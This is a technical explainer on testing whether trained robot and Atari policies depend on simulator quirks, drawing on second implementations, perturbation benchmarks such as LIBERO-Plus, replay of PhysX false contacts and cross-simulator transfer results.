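About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and in the early analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these faults, since other researchers had already used and debugged an earlier version.

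Coding agents now make a second implementation much cheaper, but the programs they write still tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent. Many programs drew a circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle. Using a different company's agent often did not help. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

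A second implementation is still useful. About half of the faults in the 1986 experiment were unique to one program, and Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million. But a policy's success in a second implementation is weaker evidence than it would be if mistakes were independent.

The tester can make the second version more independent by having someone write it from a description of the task, without seeing the original code. If the tester suspects a specific quirk, they can also check for it directly, for example by pushing a ramp into a corner of the new game at many angles to see whether it goes through. The two versions only need to differ in the detail under test.

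### Keeping one implementation for the end

Once developers use an implementation for training, the policy can learn that implementation's quirks too, so a high score there no longer shows that the policy can work without relying on them.

Even if no policy trains in a second simulator, choosing the one that scores best there inflates its score, just as training there would. If a developer tests 20 saved versions of a policy there for 100 episodes each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%, the best score will be about 87% on average. If some versions also exploit the second simulator's flaws better than others, the choice favors those versions.

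The ANYmal-C paper proposes alternating between training in Isaac Lab and testing in MuJoCo until the policy transfers satisfactorily. This may well produce a better policy, but after several rounds the MuJoCo results have influenced the training, so the developer needs a third simulator, or the real robot, for an independent test.

That third implementation is the *held-out implementation*. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends a comparable rule for laboratory robots, under which anyone claiming transfer should name the batch, apparatus or laboratory held out for the test and state in advance how closely the results must agree. The tester will usually have to fix some wiring in the held-out version too, and it is best to do this with replays and the reference agent before anyone sees the trained policy's score. Otherwise people tend to keep looking for bugs while the score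 is low and stop when it looks right.

### How many episodes to run

To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ with separate episodes in each version, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes per version. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is about 196. Success rates nearer the middle vary more, so they need larger samples. *Physical AI* gives about 356 trials per policy for telling 60% from 70%.

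Robotics experiments are often much smaller. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on robot policies that follow language instructions and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical. With 20 trials per version, a tester would detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% only about one time in seven. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a stricter protocol from the Toyota Research Institute, with 200 trials per task in simulation and 50 on hardware. Two hundred trials are just enough to detect the same fall, but with 50 a tester would detect it less than a third of the time.

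Estimating the difference in differences takes more episodes, because it combines the uncertainty of four success rates. If the trained policy falls from 90% to 80% and the reference agent stays at 90%, the tester needs about 338 episodes in each of the four combinations. If the reference agent stays at 60% instead, the tester needs about 573 in each.

**Pairing** can make many of these episodes unnecessary. The tester runs both versions from the same starting states and counts how many outcomes change. If 12% of starts change from success to failure and 2% change the other way, about 108 pairs are enough to detect the 10-point fall. Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 pairs. Saving the starting states is better than saving the random seeds, since two programs can turn the same seed into different scenes.

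Pairing also shows changes that cancel out in the totals. In another *SceneRig* experiment, a policy succeeded in 33 of 50 episodes on a real robot and in 33 of the 50 simulated copies. The transfer gap was zero, but 14 outcomes differed, seven in each direction. Some of these differences may be due to chance, so the tester should also run the original version twice to see how many outcomes change between runs.

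**To show that two versions are equally hard**, the tester has to choose a margin in advance and show that the true difference lies inside it. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a very small experiment will usually find none. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time in both versions, the tester needs about 617 episodes per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the two rates agree to within 5 points. The reference agent may therefore need more episodes than the trained policy.

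Karten and colleagues used this kind of equivalence test, but they marked one result as a pass when a standard test could not have confirmed equivalence. HalfCheetah policies trained in the translated simulator averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the reference version, a difference of 107, which is larger than their margin of 100.

**If the policy never fails** in n independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). It follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. The rule also applies to rare exploits, so if a tester watches 100 episodes and sees no failure or exploit, a 3% rate of either is still plausible.

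All these numbers assume independent episodes. If a robot moves ten objects in one episode, the ten outcomes share the same lighting and layout, so Arkhangelskiy treats the whole episode as the unit of analysis. Testing many suspected quirks also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 harmless quirks and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of quirks tested.

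### Fixing the readings in advance

Before running the trained policy, the tester should write down how they will interpret each possible result. This includes how large a drop in score matters, such as 10 points, and how much a score can change and still count as steady, such as 5 points.

The plan also needs a control change, because some policies fail after almost any alteration. The tester leaves the suspected quirk in place and changes another detail that the task doesn't require, by a similar amount. If performance drops just as much, the problem is general brittleness rather than reliance on the suspected quirk. When the tester replaces the whole implementation, the result in the first row of the table shows only that the policy depends on something that differs between the two versions.

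| Trained policy, suspect changed | Reference agent, suspect changed | Trained policy, control change | Replays and new policy in the changed version | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | Holds | Both succeed | Dependence on the suspect |
| Falls | Falls about as much | Holds | Either fails | Harder or broken copy; repair it and repeat |
| Falls | Holds | Falls about as much | Both succeed | General brittleness |
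| Holds | Holds | Holds | Both succeed | No evidence of dependence on the suspect |
| Too uncertain to call | Any result | Any result | Any result | No reading yet; run more episodes |

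## Changing one detail of the original simulator

The easiest way to test for dependence is to stay in the simulator where the policy trained, change one detail while keeping the task the same, and measure how much the success rate changes. The tester doesn't have to build a second environment or reconnect the policy's inputs and outputs, which mostly avoids errors in joint order or motor settings. After making the change, the tester can run many new episodes or rerun one recorded episode.

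### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

A robot that has learned to put a bowl on a plate should still do so when the wall behind the table changes from paint to brick. If the instruction names a cup instead of the bowl, the robot should move the cup instead. A tester needs both kinds of change, because a policy that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them but will fail when the instruction names another object.

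Two research groups have made both kinds of change to LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions. Most of the policies they tested are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they trained on, with the objects shifted too little for a person to notice. They made versions that changed the objects' colors and sizes, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the goal or the background, and ran three models for 50 episodes per task. New positions or goals brought success close to zero, though on one suite the strongest model, π0.5, still had 38% success after the objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π0 had 0%.

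The arms often reached for the place where the object used to be. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the model still closed its gripper on the empty spot. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". These observations come from individual episodes, so they don't show how common the behavior is.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. Four of the models give an idea of the range (success in percent):

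| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | New background | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 92.5 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 80.0 | 71.8 |

The camera's position is an implementation artifact, because another correct version of the same tabletop could put the camera elsewhere. But the drop counts as substrate dependence only if the new views still show enough to do the task. This can be tested by training a new policy, but not with a scripted controller, which reads the objects' positions directly from the simulator and never uses the camera. Fei and colleagues trained one of the models further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, and its success with moved cameras rose from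 55.6% to 92.8%, so most of the views did show enough.

The same training raised success from altered arm poses only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so some of those poses might have made the task impossible. Evidently few did, since the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds on 96.2% of them. Newer models' success rates also drop less overall. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one model succeeds 96.75% of the time on LIBERO and 80.03% on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, and the *ΔWAM* model falls from 98.2% to 87.8%. The best existing model that Fei and colleagues tested succeeded on 69.6% of the variants.

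A policy that fails when objects are moved has memorised positions rather than quirks of the simulator, because a new position is a new instance of the task in the same software. Several of the models Fei and colleagues tested coped well with clutter added to the table but did much worse when the target was moved.

Rewording the instructions did less damage than most other changes, so Fei and colleagues suspected the models were hardly using the instructions. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success at picking up named objects barely changed, and only the suite of long tasks showed a large drop. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero because the models tended to fetch the original object anyway. Apparently the models can infer many of the tasks from the picture alone. A benchmark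 with several possible instructions for each scene would be just as correct and would remove this clue.

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy can do on LIBERO without understanding language. They trained a small network that received a task number in place of the instruction. It succeeded in 92% to 100% of episodes on the four suites, within a point of the best published result on three of them. They chose the best of several saved versions by its test score, but even the final versions averaged 95.1%. A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't require understanding language, though a particular high-scoring model may still understand its instructions. Altering the instructions is the way to find out whether it does.

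### Staying inside the range of the training data

A policy can also fail on an altered scene because nothing like it appeared in training. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection to LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. In their own audit of five benchmarks, they made only changes that the training data covered.

One of the benchmarks, CALVIN, gives a robot chains of five instructions and scores the average number it completes. During training, the blocks on the table start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. Jiang and colleagues drew new places from the training range and changed nothing else. The average for a model called X-VLA fell from 4.17 to 3.14, and the share of chains it completed fell from 71% to 46%. The averages for two older models fell by 0.75 and 0.50.

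Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have overfitted to the narrow region the test covers. Another explanation is that the official places are easier. The three losses are similar proportions of the original scores (25%, 23% and 21%), as one would expect if the new places were harder in general. Running a scripted controller on both sets of places would help decide between the two explanations.

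Their results on SimplerEnv, another of the benchmarks, are harder to explain by difficulty alone. The task is to stack one colored block on another, and each model ran 288 episodes per condition:

| Model | Original | Instruction reversed | Blocks start on a support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT-Base | 20.8% | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 53.1% | 31.3% |
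| DB-MemVLA | 44.8% | 47.6% | 27.4% |

Reversing which block goes on top hurt the two weaker models, while raising the blocks off the table hurt the two stronger ones. This pattern would not appear if the changes simply made the task harder for every model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so a policy may do best by assuming that every block sits on the table. They acknowledge that their confidence intervals are too narrow, because the 288 original episodes repeat only 24 starting states.

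They also reran the original test on their own machines before changing anything. Some of the published scores came from runs with longer time limits, so comparing a changed run with a published score would have mixed the effect of the change with the effect of the time limit.

Testing three models on new starting states from LIBERO's own generator changed each model's success rate by less than one point, so the models had not memorised the individual test episodes. They may still have been fitted to the narrow range of states the generator produces.

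### Simplified Atari games

Researchers training policies on Atari games encountered memorisation earlier. The emulator is deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start produce the same game, and a policy can score by repeating a fixed sequence without using the screen. The usual remedy, from a 2018 protocol by Machado and colleagues, makes the emulator repeat the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the new one. The chance that 20 presses in a row all take effect on time is then 0.75²⁰, or about 3 in 1,000, so a policy has to respond to what is on the screen.

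Random repeats don't remove other shortcuts. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents can learn to position their paddle based on where the opponent's paddle is instead of where the ball is. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent didn't reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

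In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. A player who watches the ball should do at least as well as in the original game. The games' source code isn't public, so they made this and more than 200 other variations by overwriting values in the games' memory. Most of the variations make a game easier, such as one in which the cars stand still on a road that a chicken has to cross.

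Every type of agent tested did worse on the variations overall, even though training had included random repeats. As a check that the changes had not made the games harder, about 130 people each learned one of 15 games and then played an altered version of it. People improved on 13 of the 15. IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that learn from the raw screen, lost more than half its score on 10.

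This contrast between people and agents is probably inflated. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 games partly because most agents did badly on the altered versions, and people could practice during their 15 minutes with the altered game while the agents' policies stayed fixed. The human scores are still good evidence that most of the games had not become harder. Unfamiliar images cannot explain all the drops in the agents' performance, because agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped with new colors but often did much worse when the gameplay changed.

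### How large a change to make

A good first change is about as large as the variation the policy will meet in use, such as how far a camera mount might slip or how much cans differ in weight. The tester then tries smaller and larger changes, perhaps doubling the size each time, and plots success against size. This *response curve* should include a change of zero (a rerun of the original) and a change large enough to make any policy fail, which would confirm that the setting has an effect.

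Fei and colleagues turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, moved it up to twice as far away, and swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. A failure after a 2-degree turn is much stronger evidence that the policy depends on a quirk of the simulator than a failure after a 75-degree swing, because the swing can hide one object behind another.

A sound policy's performance usually stays flat near the original value and then declines as the task gets harder. A sharp peak at the original value suggests that the policy relies on that exact value. In *LIBERO-PRO*, success for OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once the object had moved more than 0.2 distance units, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. Testing a reference agent on the same changes shows how much of a decline comes from added difficulty.

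In a plot of success against the amount of change, the horizontal axis has to measure the change itself. Fei and colleagues also present curves over five difficulty levels, but they set the levels by how often four models succeeded. Those models' success rates are bound to fall from one level to the next, so the curves can't show how sensitive a model is to a given amount of change.

Each point on the curve needs enough episodes. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the LIBERO-PRO protocol, with 200 episodes for each suite and type of change.

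It is best to change one detail at a time, because a drop in success after two simultaneous changes can't simply be divided between them. If one change preserves 80% of a policy's successes and another preserves 70%, the two together should preserve 56% if their effects are independent. Fei and colleagues tried pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found lower success than independent effects would produce.

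Response curves can also expose faults in the simulator. Zhou and colleagues, whose can-and-basket study was described earlier, placed the can so that it overlapped the basket by different amounts and let the PhysX engine push it out. The can left at a median of 0.13 metres per second when the overlap was less than 10 millimetres, and at 9.4 metres per second when it was more. A jump like this is a good reason to check how the engine handles contact.

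### Replaying one episode exactly

Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard (October 2026) to check whether a simulator detail decided the outcome of a particular episode, since averages can only show that the detail matters overall. The tool attaches to a benchmark's own test program, finds suspicious contacts, replays the episode exactly, and reruns it with one physics setting changed.

SimuGuard first looks for objects that suddenly speed up. It records every physics step, which lasts 4 milliseconds in the RoboTwin benchmark. It looks for an object that has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in a single step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.

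SimuGuard next removes ordinary falls. An object that drops through a height Δz reaches a speed of √(2gΔz), and the tool keeps the event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast. After a 10-centimetre drop, the cutoff is about 2.1 metres per second. In one case, a can reached 22 metres per second, which would take a fall of about 25 metres. The last filter removes objects that sped up because the robot pushed something carrying them.

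Five engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task to be physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the flags were correct, so a person still has to check them.

**Replay** rebuilds the scene from its random seed and sends the recorded motor commands from the first step. Starting from a snapshot in the middle doesn't work, because PhysX can't fully restore its internal record of bodies in contact, so the motion drifts by millimetres or centimetres. Replay must also restore values outside the physics, such as how wide the policy commanded the gripper to open, which RoboTwin's success check uses. On a bowl-stacking task, replays of 12 failures reproduced only 7 outcomes without this value and all 12 with it. In a larger check, all 96 replayed episodes matched their recordings bit for bit.

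**A rerun** changes one setting 0.1 seconds before the first suspicious contact. Everything up to that moment is identical, so any later difference comes from the setting. Zhou and colleagues tried three changes on 21 failed episodes of the can task:

| Change | Failures that became successes | Can's median peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how fast PhysX separates overlapping bodies (1 m/s) | 18 of 21 | 1.4 m/s |
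| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.7 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.2 m/s |

The speed data also include 16 successful episodes with a suspicious contact. Only the limit kept the can slow, which suggested that the can sped up because of the way PhysX removes overlaps. When the researchers applied the changes from the first step onward, even failures with no suspicious contact turned into successes, so the result no longer identified a cause. As a control, they briefly applied the limit in 133 episodes without a suspicious contact, and no outcome changed.

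The limit treats the symptom. To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues fed the recorded positions to PhysX's contact code outside the simulator. To find the closest points of two shapes, this code builds small triangles and discards any that it considers too thin to use. If *ab* and *ac* are two sides of a triangle, measured in metres, it discards the triangle when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³.

This fixed threshold is too high for small objects. A right triangle with two 1.8-centimetre sides is usable, but the code discards it. The search then stops early at the wrong points, and the engine can report the gap between two objects plus the thickness of one as an overlap. This produced the two-centimetre overlaps on the can task, where the pieces were typically 1.5 centimetres apart. A later PhysX version uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶. With that value, all 20 false contacts the researchers had traced disappeared,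 and four real ones kept their depth.

### When the simulator is at fault

LingBot-VA, the model in the experiments with the can, failed 44 times on five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers. Forty of those failures contained a suspicious contact, compared with 12 of 146 failures on the benchmark's other 45 tasks.

A suspicious contact in a failed episode may not have caused the failure. When Zhou and colleagues reran the 40 failures with a brief speed limit on only the ejected object, 21 succeeded. An ejection can also lead to success, as when a can flies up and lands back in the basket. Of the 19 successful episodes with a suspicious contact, 10 failed in the rerun.

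RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations lost the can in the same way, which is the clearest evidence that the simulator is at fault. The demonstrations serve as a reference agent because they use the exact position of every object. RoboTwin scores a policy only on starting positions where the demonstration succeeds, so the flaw also influenced which positions entered the test. Over 60 starting positions, the smaller threshold cut the number of demonstrations with a suspicious contact from 18 to 1.

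A tester who skips this check can easily blame the policy for a fault in the simulator. Increasing the can's mass from 10 to 100 grams for the whole evaluation raised LingBot-VA's success rate from 74% to 96%. A tester who didn't know about the false contacts might conclude that the model can't handle light objects. The program that decides whether an attempt succeeded can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) found such programs marking failed attempts as successes and successful ones as failures.

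### Four scores for the same policy

Once a tester knows which episodes contain a suspicious contact, there are several ways to correct the score. Zhou and colleagues compared four on the five container tasks, for LingBot-VA and a second model, HyVLA:

| Scoring rule | What it assumes | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every episode as recorded | Every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
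| Replay flagged episodes with a brief speed limit | The policy would still have chosen the recorded actions | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Drop flagged episodes | They were as hard as the rest | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Run new episodes with the limit always on | The limit affects nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes. Replaying the 59 flagged episodes adds 21 successes and removes 10, which gives 227/260, or 87.3%. Dropping the flagged episodes instead leaves 197 successes in 201, or 98.0%. If each flagged episode could have succeeded or failed, the success rate could be anywhere from 75.8% to 98.5%.

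HyVLA scores higher in the original results, but LingBot-VA scores higher when the tester drops the flagged episodes. Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay score as their single estimate. But when they repaired the threshold and ran 100 new episodes with each model, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 and HyVLA in 94. These results are closer to the scores from dropping episodes than to the replay scores. The replay score was probably too low because a recorded sequence of actions can't adapt when the can lands differently.

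### Recorded actions and fresh decisions

Replaying recorded actions tests whether those exact movements would have succeeded without the false contact, whereas running the policy afresh tests how often it succeeds under the changed physics, when it can adjust to what happens. The two tests can give opposite impressions of the same repair. When Zhou and colleagues replayed 197 successful LingBot-VA episodes in the repaired engine, 27 failed, although none of the 197 had contained a suspicious contact. The new threshold slightly changes ordinary grasps, so the recorded movements gradually stopped matching the scene. The replays alone would suggest that the repair had made the tasks harder, but in fresh episodes the same model succeeded more often with the repair than without it.

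A fresh run with the change needs a matching fresh run without it, because the policy may avoid the problem by chance. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues replayed each of the 21 failed can episodes up to one second before the first suspicious contact and then let the policy take over. Fifteen succeeded with a cap on the can's speed and 10 succeeded with the physics unchanged, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.18).

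A repair can also lower success on tasks that were working. With the speed limit on throughout, LingBot-VA's success on the can task rose from 67 to 81 of 90 episodes. On a similar task with other objects, it fell from 18 to 10 of 20, and HyVLA's success at putting bread in a basket fell from 20 to 14 of 20. The limit also slows the separation of bodies that actually overlap, which probably interferes with contacts that these tasks need. The smaller threshold corrects the faulty calculation itself. On 39 tasks outside the container group, Zhou and colleagues found that LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes with this repair and 721 without it.

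## Running a robot policy in another physics engine

Running the unchanged policy in a different physics engine replaces the contact solver, the time-stepping method and the motor model at once, so the tester doesn't have to guess which of them the policy relies on. Changing one setting of the original simulator leaves the rest of its code in place, along with any unsuspected flaws.

### What differs when the robot is the same

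A robot's description file lists its links, joints, masses and shapes. Two engines can load the same file and still simulate different robots, because the file omits some quantities and each engine fills them in with its own defaults. *SKooP* (2026) gives an example from legged robots. A motor's rotor adds inertia to the joint it drives, and Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA training simulator, sets this inertia to zero by default. Setting it to zero in MuJoCo caused failure. With a value of 0.005 kg m², the robot never failed in the reported tests, though it turned less accurately in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym.

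Converting the file to another format can also change the robot. In *RFW-W* (2026), which describes a large library of simulated objects, exporting the objects to two formats changed their mass by at most about 1.5 parts per million. But replacing the stored mass distribution of 31 objects with a solid filling reduced the share of drop tests that met the paper's criteria by about 9 percentage points in MuJoCo and in another simulator, Genesis, and by 7.5 in Isaac Sim. An importer that recomputes inertia from an object's outer shape could have a similar effect.

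Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015), in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, built the same models in MuJoCo, PhysX, Havok, and the open-source engines Bullet and ODE. They found that even damping, a motor's resistance to motion, meant different things in different engines. Bullet's built-in damping value was roughly the fraction of a joint's velocity to keep at the next step, so they wrote their own motor controller for Bullet. PhysX and Havok left out Coriolis forces, which arise when parts of a rotating body move. These results describe the engines as they were in 2015. The three researchers had also developed MuJoCo, which did best on the robotics tests.

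In their most relevant test, a simulated robot hand gripped a capsule while the arm swung around. The largest time step at which the hand kept its grip was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. The hand held the capsule in all four engines when the steps were small enough. A larger step therefore changes the simulated physics, and a policy can become fitted to those changes. A tester can check for this before changing engines by halving the time step in the original simulator while keeping the policy's control rate fixed.

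### Soft contact, hard contact and friction

The largest differences usually concern contact. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, start from three rules for rigid bodies. Two bodies push on each other only while they touch. Friction can't exceed the coefficient μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, whatever its direction. When surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the motion. Solving for all three at once is difficult, so common engines relax at least one:

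| Contact model | Force only while touching | Same friction limit in every direction | Friction directly opposes sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, Bullet, ODE | yes | no | no |
| MuJoCo, Drake | no | yes | yes |
| RaiSim | yes | yes | no |

Le Lidec and colleagues wrote their own versions of these solvers in one program with the same collision detection, so they could attribute differences in motion to the contact calculation.

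The model in the first row replaces the circular friction limit with a square one. If μ is the friction coefficient and N is the pressing force, friction can reach μN along each of two axes, and so √2 μN, or 41% more, along the diagonal. In a test, a cube that should have slid in a straight line veered sideways.

MuJoCo's model keeps the circular limit but allows a sliding body to feel a contact force before it touches the surface. The body then slides at a height of

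h = μ v Δt,

where v is the sliding speed and Δt the time step. With μ = 0.8, a speed of 1 metre per second and a step of 5 milliseconds, it hovers 4 millimetres above the ground. The gap disappears when the body stops sliding.

MuJoCo's contacts are also *soft*: bodies sink into each other slightly, as if a stiff spring separated them. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo chooses this softness to make the equations easier to solve, not to match the material. MuJoCo also softens friction, so an object that should stay still can move a little. PhysX uses *hard* contact, which doesn't let bodies sink into each other, and a solver that corrects one contact at a time over many rounds. Solvers of this type work poorly when a heavy body rests on a light one. In an extreme test with a one-tonne body on top of a one-gram body, they reached the limit on rounds before finding a valid answer.

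A policy trained with hard contact may rely on the ground pushing back immediately. In *Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Sim-to-Sim Transfer on Quadruped Robots*, the ANYmal-C robot walked with a similar gait in PhysX and MuJoCo after the experimenters adjusted its motors. In MuJoCo, its body moved further up and down and its legs shared the load differently. Over 25 seconds, the root-mean-square difference between the two paths was about 0.4 metres in each horizontal direction. A policy that took contact forces as input, which this one did not, would have received quite different inputs in the two engines.

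Some of those force differences have no physical meaning. When a robot stands on four feet, many combinations of forces produce the same motion, and the solver determines which one the simulator reports. In *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) derive such effects for current simulators and trace lift-off and creep to the simplified equations. They also stress the step before the solver runs, in which the engine finds where two shapes touch, and cite a study by Erleben in which none of eight methods found the right contact points in every test. Two engines with identical contact equations can therefore disagree. The false contacts that threw the can out of the basket in RoboTwin came from this step.

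### PolySim's experiment

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to imitate 14 motions of varying difficulty. They trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, and kept MuJoCo for testing. Their software matched friction, motor gains, gravity and time step as far as each simulator's settings allowed, and converted units and joint ranges. They did not randomise physical parameters in this comparison. An attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts exceeded 0.5 metres at any moment.

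Each row below shows the success rates of policies trained in one simulator:

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

Allowing for rounding, all these rates are multiples of 1/140, so there were probably ten attempts at each of the 14 motions. Attempts at the same motion are not independent, but the gaps between the rates are far too large to dismiss as chance.

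### Reading the matrix

The diagonal entries, where each policy runs in the simulator it was trained in, show that the motions are possible in all three simulators. No policies were trained in MuJoCo, so it has no such entry. Low scores in MuJoCo may be partly because the motions are harder in the MuJoCo version, or because the software connects the robot to MuJoCo less well. Training one set of policies in MuJoCo would help settle this.

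Each row shows one policy's transfer gaps. The Isaac Sim policy loses 36 points in Genesis, 81 in Isaac Gym and 92 in MuJoCo. A tester with only one extra simulator would see only one of these losses. The choice of simulator also affects which policy looks better. In Genesis, the Isaac Sim policy scores 60.0% and the Isaac Gym policy scores 22.9%, but in MuJoCo they score 3.6% and 50.0%. A single score for robustness to other simulators would hide this reversal.

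Each column shows how policies trained in other simulators perform in one simulator. Both outside policies do badly in Isaac Gym, at 14.3% and 4.3%, while those moved to Isaac Sim reach 32.1% and 72.1%. The Isaac Gym version seems to require behavior that policies don't learn in the others. The cause could be the physics or the code around it. Running a hand-written balancing controller in all four simulators would help show which.

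Success rates for transfer between two simulators often depend on the direction. The Isaac Gym policy succeeds 22.9% of the time in Genesis, but the Genesis policy succeeds only 4.3% of the time in Isaac Gym. If transfer depended only on how much the simulators' physics differ, the two rates would be about equal. Possibly, a policy trained in a more demanding simulator has to learn a safety margin that then helps it in other simulators. This explanation fits the Isaac Gym policy's good result in MuJoCo but not its poor results in Isaac Sim and Genesis.

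Similar physics doesn't guarantee good transfer either. *RFW-W* reports dropping 2,257 objects in four engines, from three heights and in five starting orientations. An object passed in an engine if enough of its drops stayed within limits on movement, rotation and overlap. All four engines gave the same result for 80.8% of the objects, and MuJoCo and Genesis agreed most often, on 94.2%. Yet the Genesis policy succeeded only 12.1% of the time in MuJoCo. One result was so common that, based on the published statistics, MuJoCo and Genesis would have agreed on about 78% of objects by chance. More importantly, the drop test involves no motors and no policy reacting to small errors 50 times a second.

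Average tracking error is a poor substitute for the success rate in such a matrix. In MuJoCo, the Isaac Sim policy had a lower average body position error than the Isaac Gym policy (175 versus 214 millimetres), even though it nearly always failed and the Isaac Gym policy succeeded half the time. This could happen if attempts end when they fail, before the errors have had time to grow.

### Two simulators with the same engine

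Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, but policies moved between them had success rates of only 32.1% in one direction and 14.3% in the other. The Genesis policy, which had never trained with PhysX, did better in Isaac Sim than the Isaac Gym policy.

The most likely causes are in the code and settings around the engine, such as how the simulator turns a target joint angle into a torque, how it models rotor inertia, how it imports the robot's shapes, and which of PhysX's solvers it uses. The two simulators also use different versions of PhysX. Lei and colleagues tried to match the settings but did not test which remaining difference mattered. A wiring error such as a wrong joint order could also produce low scores.

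Another of their results makes a simple incompatibility less likely. A policy trained in Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim together succeeded in every attempt in both. One policy can therefore perform the motions in both simulators, and the policies trained in just one had learned something that did not carry over to the other. The joint policy might still recognise which simulator it is in from how the robot responds, and behave differently in each.

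Isaac Lab can run either PhysX or Newton with much of the same training software, which can help separate the effects of the engine from those of the surrounding code. If a policy still works after switching engines in Isaac Lab but fails in Isaac Gym, the contact solver is unlikely to be the cause.

### Training on several simulators at once

The policy trained in all three simulators succeeded in 56.4% of attempts in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 52.8 percentage points over training in Isaac Sim alone, which gave the lowest MuJoCo success rate of the three. The improvement was 44.3 points over training in Genesis alone and only 6.4 points over training in Isaac Gym alone.

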